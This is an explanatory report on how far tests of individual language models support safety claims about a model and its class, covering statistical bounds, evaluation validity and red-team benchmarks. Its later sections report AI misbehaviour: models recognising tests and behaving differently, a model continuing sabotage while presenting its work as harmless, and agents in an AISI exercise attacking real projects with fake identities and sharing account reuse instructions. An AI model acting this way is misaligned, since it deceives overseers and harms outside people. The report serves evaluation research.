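# Validating safety claims about a class of AI models from tests on individual models and reference cases

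## What does it mean to claim that a kind of AI system is safe?

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that the system will not cause a specified harm, or will cause it no more often than a specified rate, under specified conditions. Developers make such claims when they release a product, and regulators rely on them when deciding whether it may stay on the market. Such a claim often covers a group of systems, such as a whole product line, everything that customers build on a given model, or every model below some level of ability. Each test, however, covers only one model, with one set of instructions and tools, on a finite list of inputs, so anyone making the wider claim must argue that the results also apply to untested systems and inputs.

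Older industries also make safety claims about a whole class of products after testing only a few. A car maker wrecks one car in a crash test and sells a million others, but it can use the design drawings to show that the others have the same steel in the same places. Large language models, the AI systems that matter most here, have no equivalent drawings of their behaviour.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

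A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the making of an AI system into sourcing data, pretraining, post-training and integration. In pretraining, developers have the model guess what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters slightly so that each guess would have been better. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training, developers make it more useful by training it further on sample conversations and rewarding the answers they prefer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

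Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand medical questions. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that this costs little compared with training a new model, so developers can derive many models from one. In the last step, integration, the developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user input), gives the model tools such as web search, and may add filters that block some inputs or outputs.

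Developers don't write a model's behaviour into its parameters line by line. They supply examples and rewards, and the training process finds numbers that fit them. Many developers publish a "model specification". In the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to compliance with the EU's AI Act, the term means an account of how the developer *intends* the model to operate, which may differ from how it does operate. Nobody can read the model's actual behaviour off the training data either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists predicting what data a model needs to learn a particular behaviour among the research frontiers. Even developers often find it hard to predict how a model will behave, according to a passage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that Computer Weekly's *Second ever international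 AI safety report published* reproduces. They therefore run the model to see how it behaves.

### Four claims of growing scope

"Our model is safe" can mean at least four things. We illustrate them with an invented model called Heron and a single harm, giving someone workable instructions for making a nerve agent.

| What the claim covers | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This model in this configuration | "Heron, with our system prompt and filters, will not give these instructions to users of our tutoring app." | One such answer to a user of the app |
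| This model in any use | "Heron will not give these instructions, whatever prompts, tools or filters surround it." | One such answer anywhere, for instance after a customer swaps the system prompt for another |
| All models derived from it | "Neither Heron nor any model that someone fine-tunes from it will give these instructions." | One fine-tuned copy that gives them |
| All models of a class | "No model that descends from any base our company trains by the Heron method will give these instructions." | One such model that gives them, including a model that nobody has built yet |

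A model class, as in the last row, is any set of models that share a stated feature, such as a base model, a training procedure, a developer or a level of capability. Each of the four example claims includes the one above it, so one bad answer in the tutoring app refutes all four, but a thousand good answers there add little support for the lower three. Real claims usually state a failure rate, such as "fewer than one conversation in ten million". A single bad answer does not refute such a claim, but enough of them make the stated rate hard to believe. Supporting a very low rate takes more failure-free tests than most people expect.

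The word "model" can refer to more than one of these scopes. The Code's glossary allows one model to have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In a risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Developers use it to mean a single version when they compare one model with another. Both uses are sensible, but someone who applies a finding from a comparison to a risk assessment widens the claim without adding any evidence.

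### Direct evidence, reference evidence, and where the inference can break

The target system is the model that the claim is about, in its stated configuration and use. Direct evidence comes from tests on that system. Reference evidence comes from tests on a reference case, which is something else that is supposed to resemble the target system. A reference case may be an earlier model from the same family, a model in which researchers have planted a fault, or a substitute problem whose right answers they can check.

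Even with direct evidence alone, the tester has to infer how a system will behave in real use from how it behaved on test inputs. Users will enter inputs that were not tested, and the mix of situations that the system meets in service, which engineers call the operational profile, may be very different from the mix in the tests. General-purpose models make this worse because people can combine tasks at will, as in Burden's example of a request to solve an equation through Latin poetry. He adds that the number of test samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which tasks vary.

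Safety claims about a family of models require a further inference, from one model to the others. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a realistic example: a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (three models in Anthropic's Claude line) together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. It is plausible that Sonnet is also safe, since the models share a developer and presumably much of their training, but the inference fails if the safeguards work differently in Sonnet.

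Another inference goes from a reference case to the target. Suppose researchers train a small model to lie, build a detector that catches its lies, and conclude that the detector will also catch lies in a far larger model that nobody trained to lie. Their conclusion depends on whether the two kinds of lying are similar in whatever respect the detector picks up. Philosophers of science have long argued about what could justify such an inference.

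### Internal, construct and external validity

Researchers who study AI tests have borrowed a vocabulary from psychology and the social sciences for saying what a test result is good for.

A test has internal validity when its result is true of the test setting and does not come from flaws in the method. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), gives the example that rephrasing a benchmark's questions can substantially change the same model's score. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests phrased one way and 80% phrased another way, the result of a test that uses only the first phrasing is partly due to that phrasing.

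A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The GPQA benchmark consists of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time, and some developers treat a high score as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. In the Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted more evidence for the claim about specialised science in general, and judged the claim about general reasoning largely unsupported. Testers make the same mistake with safety when they see a model refuse to write a phishing email and record that it "cannot write phishing emails", because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

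External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions, inputs and systems that produced it. Meta tested how readily its Llama 3 model complied with requests for harmful content. The test did not account for what happens once someone removes the safeguards, which is cheap to do by fine-tuning, so Paskov and colleagues conclude that the result is a poor proxy for real-world risk. Their criticism would hold even if Meta's numbers were entirely accurate, because the numbers bear on the first row of the table above and the criticism concerns the third.

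Burden splits external validity in two. One part concerns situations: does the laboratory result carry over to deployment? The other concerns subjects, and here he imagines giving a dog a human intelligence test. The dog scores nothing, in part because it cannot read. A test that worked on people, or on last year's models, may misfire on a new model in just this way. (The literature does not agree on how the kinds of validity fit together. Paskov and colleagues place construct validity inside external validity, while Burden follows the psychologist Messick and does the reverse. Not much turns on this, so long as someone asks both questions.)

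### One passed test, two conclusions

An invented case shows how much a conclusion about safety depends on assumptions. A model passes all 200 items of a test, each of which gives it a chance to hide a mistake from its user. Before seeing the result, two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each thought there was a 10% chance that the model was unsafe, meaning that it would hide mistakes in real work. Both also accept that a safe model will misread and fail about one item in 200, so it gets a perfect score with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

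Ana assumes that an unsafe model behaves the same way in a test as at work, and would hide a mistake in 5% of the items. Its chance of a perfect score is then 0.95²⁰⁰, about 0.000035. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the model is unsafe becomes

(0.1 × 0.000035) / (0.1 × 0.000035 + 0.9 × 0.37) ≈ 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. She is ready to approve it.

Ben assumes that an unsafe model can tell when it is in a test and behaves perfectly for as long as the test lasts. Its chance of a perfect score is 1, and his probability becomes

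(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.37) ≈ 0.23.

The clean test result has more than doubled his suspicion. Neither of them has made an arithmetic mistake, and another 200 items of the same sort would only widen their disagreement.

Some evidence supports Ben's assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, an ability usually called evaluation awareness, and that this makes testing before release less reliable. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of the broader trait of situational awareness and rated its presence "weakly implausible", partly because the positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The review covered systems available up to mid-2025, and it described this rating as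 the most sensitive to scoring of all its ratings. On present evidence, it would be rash to assume, as Ana does, that awareness plays no part.

### "Declare and Justify"

If so much depends on assumptions, an obvious remedy is to make developers write them down. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed this from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. They want regulation to require developers to identify the key assumptions behind their evaluations and to justify them as part of the case for safety. Three of the assumptions they single out are:

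- comprehensive threat modelling: the testers have thought of the ways in which the model could do serious harm;
- proxy task validity: the test task is a fair stand-in for the dangerous one, so that failure at the first means failure at the second;
- adequate capability elicitation: the testers got the model to do the best it can, and did not mistake a half-hearted performance for a lack of ability.

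They treat forecasts about future models separately, with assumptions of their own.

Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt AI development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, or if the developer cannot adequately justify the assumptions behind those evaluations. They also hold that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore be stopping developers today, including some whose models are harmless. Supporters can answer that the burden of proof belongs with the developer when the possible harm is very large. An opponent will say that a rule nobody can satisfy does not help anyone tell dangerous models from safe ones. Ana and Ben could both accept that developers should declare their assumptions without agreeing on the halt.

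The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes close to what Barnett and Thiergart asked for, at least on paper. Developers who sign it must report to the EU's AI Office in detail why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. They must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. They must update the report if one of the listed conditions comes about, or if new developments materially undermine the external validity of the tests. These particular duties only require reporting, however, and developers can show compliance with the AI Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission.

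Researchers have made similar demands. Salaudeen and colleagues would require developers to state, before a system is used in a critical area such as healthcare, which claims their evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard record of the context of an evaluation, with six headings, including who the auditors were, what resources they had and who reviewed the work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist for people who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writers using the checklist check, among other things, whether they have looked for evidence against their claim and whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible with each other.

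In practice, developers don't always state the assumptions behind their safety claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' safety policies, partly on whether they clearly outline the assumptions their safeguards depend on. One framework scored 50% on this criterion because it acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not specify them. The paper also names some assumptions that a developer using automated monitoring might rely on: that the model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reaches its answer, that the people playing the attackers are good at it, and that the monitor and the model do not collude. If any of these is false, an unsafe system can pass the developer's own test.

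A more recent review examined an actual safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers explicitly state why they believe an evaluation generalises to the deployment they are worried about, and the limits of that generalisation. It also recommends explicit models of the system under assurance and its deployment environment. External reviewers still had to ask for these things in 2026, which suggests that developers do not yet routinely state scope and assumptions.

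### Testing the system itself, or testing stand-ins

People who accept all of this still disagree about which evidence should carry the weight.

On one view, a safety claim must rest on tests of the system itself. The best argument for this view is that test results change easily. Paskov and colleagues cite a large body of research in which prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model meaningfully changed the results. If a new prompt can change one model's results, a different model's results are a weak basis for approving the first. Car makers know which differences between two cars matter in a crash, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which differences in training affect whether a model deceives its users. Until somebody does, a model's resemblance to one that has been tested is only a reason to test it too.

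The opposing view is that for some risks only reference cases can be tested. For example, researchers cannot responsibly let a model try to copy itself across the internet and resist removal to see whether it would. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies on eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of them scored each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. None of the 19 reached high external validity, which they write may be "structurally unachievable under responsible research practices" for the most dangerous properties. They acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. They recommend more realistic test environments, monitoring after release and independent evaluators, and do not themselves conclude that reference cases should replace direct tests. But they concede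 that in the most severe scenarios monitoring might miss the incident or detect it too late for recovery. Some of the evidence needed before such an incident therefore has to come from systems and settings where the real harm cannot happen.

Defenders of direct testing can rightly reply that its limits do not make evidence from stand-ins any stronger. Such evidence is only as good as the argument that the stand-in resembles the target, which is hardest to check for the gravest risks. But direct tests have a similar weakness. The warning signs that Uuk and colleagues reviewed often came from artificial settings, and testing a real model in a mock-up of the world also requires an argument that the mock-up is close enough.

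How much the dispute matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about Heron in the tutoring app, and testers can safely let the harm happen in a laboratory, they can test for it directly and have no good excuse not to. If the claim covers a class that includes models nobody has built, some of the evidence has to come from other models, however good or bad that evidence is. The hard cases are those where the model already exists but the harm is too serious to let happen in a test.

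## How much can tests on a system show about that same system?

Suppose Heron's developer limits its safety claim to this version in the tutoring app, with its present system prompt and filters. All the evidence comes directly from that system. Testers hold n conversations with it, and none ends with instructions for making a nerve agent. How low a failure rate can the developer claim?

### Three over n

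Let p be the probability that one conversation, drawn at random from real use, ends in failure. If conversations don't influence one another, Heron passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so a tester can ask which value of p would make it a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

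p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The true rate may be far below this limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

The 200 passed items in Ana and Ben's case give an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, Heron has to pass about 300,000 tests. If it then held an assumed 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million passed tests.

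A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a tester who finds one needs to run over 50% more tests, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers had this problem long before AI developers did. The most often quoted requirement for critical airliner equipment is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software meets such a target.

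The usual practice is to run a program, repair whatever fails and run it again. Littlewood and Strigini applied a statistical model to the test records of a command and control system that had gone through this process. A few rows of their table are enough to show the trend:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
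| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the first row and the last, the running time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of running.

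What if the program runs without failing at all? Suppose it has done so for a time t₀, and that failures arrive at random at some constant but unknown rate. An observer who starts out treating all rates as equally plausible should then believe that the program will survive a further time t with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another thousand, and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. Before engineers could give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, they would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

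An observer may have good reasons to start out more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer already gave it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test added only four percentage points.

Good engineering practice is the obvious source of prior confidence in a program. Suppose that a development method has been used n times and the program really met its target every time. Someone who knew nothing about the method beforehand should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This estimate is generous, because for most development methods there is little evidence that the programs really met their targets, and there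 is no agreed measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Good practice and clean tests together support more confidence than either does alone, but they judge that the gain is not dramatic.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for its first failure. The expected wait was 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

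Butler and Finelli's paper also discusses a common way around the problem, which is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Testers also can't establish independence by watching for joint failures. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no such failure. An AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate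 of its output filter also assumes independence, but a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the filter for the same reason.

Unlike with flight computers, testers can run thousands of conversations with a language model at once, much faster than users would produce them. Butler and Finelli allowed for testing that runs faster than normal use. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could reach their target. Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubt then becomes whether testers can trust the test equipment and whatever decides if an output is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, such as the one failure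 in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that others often attributed to them. How much testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. They said that if they were rewriting their original paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence, meaning the probability that the claim and the assumptions behind it are true.

### What published safety tests have the power to show

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs play the attacker and try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from such a test:

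- statistical sufficiency: the test has enough trials to tell a real difference from chance;
- distributional validity: the test inputs represent the inputs that the model will meet in use;
- structural generalisation: a pass reflects a lasting property of the model, and not familiarity with the wording of the test.

Kaur checked eight widely used test suites against the first condition. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520. A suite needs about 3,000 prompts to keep that chance below 5%, as the 3/n bound predicts, but the largest of the eight has 2,100. For a model that fails on one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

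Showing that one model is safer than another is harder. Kaur simulated comparisons between a model with a 1% failure rate and one with half that rate. The chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. To detect it 80% of the time, a tester would need nearly 3,700 prompts for each model. These figures reflect the suites' size and not their quality, since Kaur assumed the failure rates and one suite measures how often models refuse harmless requests, not how often they produce harmful output.

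The same paper covers how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, the reviewer's probability for the worse rate falls from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidate rates are one in 100 and one in 200, it falls to about 7%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur calculates that with at most 100,000 independent prompts, no clean result can halve the odds of the worse rate against a rate half as high once the worse rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Running ten million automated tests would lower this threshold a hundredfold, and comparing the worse rate with zero instead of with half of itself would halve it.

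For harms rarer than that, Kaur would look for tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, rather than larger benchmarks. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a skilled attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much at a failure rate of one in 1,000. To measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, a laboratory has to run it on a model that it knows to be capable of the harm, and Kaur says that almost no laboratories report the result. A laboratory also has to count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends.

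### Five assumptions behind the bound

For any n, the 3/n bound holds only under five conditions, all of which are in doubt for language models: testers draw their tests from the operational profile, the trials are independent, the system stays the same, somebody recognises every failure, and the model behaves the same under test as in use.

**The operational profile.** Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to test in one environment and predict reliability in another. Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and another adversarial benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The difference is expected, since the benchmark designers wanted to imitate attackers and the real queries came mostly from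 ordinary users. But a clean result on such prompts doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in use unless someone can show how the two kinds of input are related.

In practice, the link between test results and harm in use is often missing. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% evaluate only risks their designers had defined in advance, and that 79% rely on the share of passes and failures, which readers then take for a probability of harm. But two systems with similar failure rates on a benchmark can differ by a factor of ten in how often they fail in use, because users send one of them such requests more often. Failure rates are even more misleading when there are attackers, who don't sample prompts at random. Someone who finds the one prompt in a million that works can send it repeatedly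 and share it with others.

**Independent trials.** Test writers often produce prompts from templates, and a model that passes one version of a question will tend to pass the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Heron's 300,000 tests then count as about 88,000 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 3.4 in 100,000. The correction is approximate, as Kaur notes, but it always raises the limit.

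Published reports seldom include the counts a reader needs to estimate a model's failure rate. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 says that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. But the testers scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of bad responses. That is the number that matters to users, because they receive individual responses. In nine such reports by AI developers, Kaur found only one measure with exact counts of both failures and trials.

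The limit applies only to the version that passed the tests. If testers find a fault and the developer trains it away, the retrained model is a new system with no test record. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a repair can introduce a new fault, that this can make the program worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures. In conventional software, a programmer can identify the lines that changed, but further training may adjust any of a language model's billions of parameters. If Heron's developer retrains it every month, they will also have to repeat the 300,000 tests every month, unless results on one version can count for the next.

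**Recognised failures.** People can't feasibly read 300,000 conversations, so developers use another model to score them. If this judge detects a share s of the failures, finding none in n conversations limits the true failure rate to 3/(sn). For example, a judge that detects half of the failures limits the rate of *detected* failures to 3/n but the true rate to only 6/n.

A judge who sees only what the user sees may have a low s. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested how models behaved when they took over work in which sabotage was already under way. In the cases where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it privately reasoned about it while presenting its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. AISI doesn't know why. A search of the full records can also miss failures. After Claude models reached real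 systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The search left out some transcripts, and a fourth incident was found only in August 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

**Behaviour unchanged by testing.** The formula can also account for Ben's worry in the earlier example. Suppose Heron recognises 90% of tests as tests, behaves perfectly in those, and behaves as usual in the rest. Then only 30,000 of the 300,000 tests count, and the limit rises tenfold to 1 in 10,000. If Heron recognises every test, the tests set no limit. Kaur adds that if a model sticks to one strategy for as long as it believes it is being tested, more prompts can only reveal that strategy in more detail.

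AISI lists evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its own sabotage tests. In October 2026, Anthropic reran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, and the results made it clearer how much a model's understanding of its situation can matter. According to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), the model started the attack in 83% of the reruns. When researchers added remarks about the risk to real people to the model's earlier reasoning, the figure fell to 13%. Adding those remarks is not the same as telling a model whether it is in a test, but the result suggests that tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks it is in a game may do things that it would not do to people it believed were real. In the separate incidents that led to the transcript search, Anthropic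 had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

### Tests that stop too early

Some safety claims are about what a model can do rather than how often it does it. For example, a developer may argue that Heron is safe because it couldn't break into a company's network if it tried. Failed attempts are evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

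AISI measured how the number of tokens a model can use affects its progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For most models and token budgets, AISI averaged the number of steps completed over five to 15 runs. Models kept completing more steps as the budget grew, up to the largest one tested, which was 100 million tokens for the newer models. Stopping at ten million tokens would therefore have understated how far these models could get.

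A result of this kind is a lower limit on ability. Running the same test a thousand more times with the same budget makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show what an attacker with more money or time could get out of the model. Kaur similarly points out that ordinary prompts would seldom bring out rare outputs even in a model that could produce them, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model can't.

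### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

If testers can't run 300 million tests, perhaps they can run 10,000 and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes doing this by estimating, for each test query, the probability that the model will respond with the harmful behaviour. These probabilities can provide more information than a count of passes and failures, even when the behaviour never appears. For example, two queries may both have drawn harmless answers, although one had a 1 in 100 chance of drawing a harmful answer and the other had a 1 in a billion chance.

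The risk in deployment depends mostly on the worst queries, and a larger sample will contain worse ones. Write Q(n) for the harm probability of the worst query that one would expect among n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. The paper assumes the one known as Gumbel, which leads to the rule

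−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵃ,

where the researchers fit C and a to the worst queries in their sample.

As an invented example, suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a harm probability of 1 in 22,000, and the worst of 10,000 has one of 1 in 150. Then −ln Q has fallen from 10 to 5. If it keeps halving each time the sample grows a hundredfold, it will be 2.5 for a million queries and 1.25 for 100 million. The worst query would then have a harm probability of about 8% in a million queries and 29% in 100 million. A tester who ran each of the 10,000 queries once would very probably have seen no failures.

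The forecast's accuracy depends on estimating the tail correctly. The method requires test queries from the same distribution as real ones, and the paper acknowledges that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail. If the worst failures come from a kind of request missing from the sample, a curve fitted to the other requests will not predict them.

Software engineers have experience with such curves. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of six measured failure rates, one for each bug removed from a program. The line fits well on the usual measure, with a correlation of −0.91, but at the third bug it gives a failure rate of about 0.018, seven times the measured rate of 0.0026. A line with errors that large inside the data is a poor basis for extrapolating over another 11 orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli did so only to show that even a perfect fit wouldn't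 help, because finding the last necessary bug would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that no single model of this kind was accurate in all circumstances. Their remedy was to compare each model's earlier predictions for a program with what happened next. Anyone who forecasts rare AI behaviour can do the same by predicting from a small sample and checking against a larger one, but only up to the largest sample they can collect.

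### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model worked as an agent, using tools and taking many steps by itself, and had to find protected data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

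Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval, if the runs were independent trials with the same failure rate, goes from 4.0% to 14.6%. But the rate was clearly not the same for every model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

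The overall figure of 8.2% is an average over the mix of models that AISI happened to run, and more runs of Mythos 5 would probably have raised it. The last row also doesn't show that the other five models are free of the problem. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 28%.

The runs were not independent either, so the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals in the table. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The count also depended on someone noticing the behaviour, which began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself, so a tester who had only checked whether the agents found the data might have recorded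 no incident.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. The figures therefore don't show how either model would behave with its usual filters, on other tasks, or when used by ordinary customers. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

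Tests on one model don't cover later models. Radar Digital reports that when Anthropic reran the worst case, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement on one scenario, which Anthropic chose because Mythos 5 had already failed in it. The 83% therefore doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in general, and the newer models' lower rates provide little evidence about faults that nobody has found yet.

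## When does a result on one model hold for other models of its class?

Suppose the company that makes Heron trains five models by the same method. Testers hold 10,000 conversations with each, and all 50,000 end safely. The company wants to claim that every model trained by this method is safe, including the ones it will train next year.

### Fifty thousand tests, five models

The 3/n bound puts the average failure rate across the five siblings below 6 in 100,000. It doesn't apply to the rest of the class, because the sample size for a claim about the class is the number of models tested, which is only five.

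Call a model bad if it fails at least once in 1,000 conversations on average. A bad model has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through 10,000 conversations cleanly, so the testers can be fairly sure that none of the five is bad. If a share f of the whole class is bad, and the five are a random draw from it, the chance of drawing no bad ones is (1 − f)⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

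At 95% confidence, then, up to 45% of the class could be bad. Another million conversations with each sibling would not lower that figure. Only more models can:

| Models tested, none of them bad | Upper limit on the share of bad models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the company can run only 50,000 conversations, it learns more about the class by spreading them over 59 models, at about 847 each. Each model then gets a weaker test, since one that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 43% chance of passing all 847. If all 59 models pass, the limit still falls to about 9%. However, adding models to the test costs much more than adding conversations.

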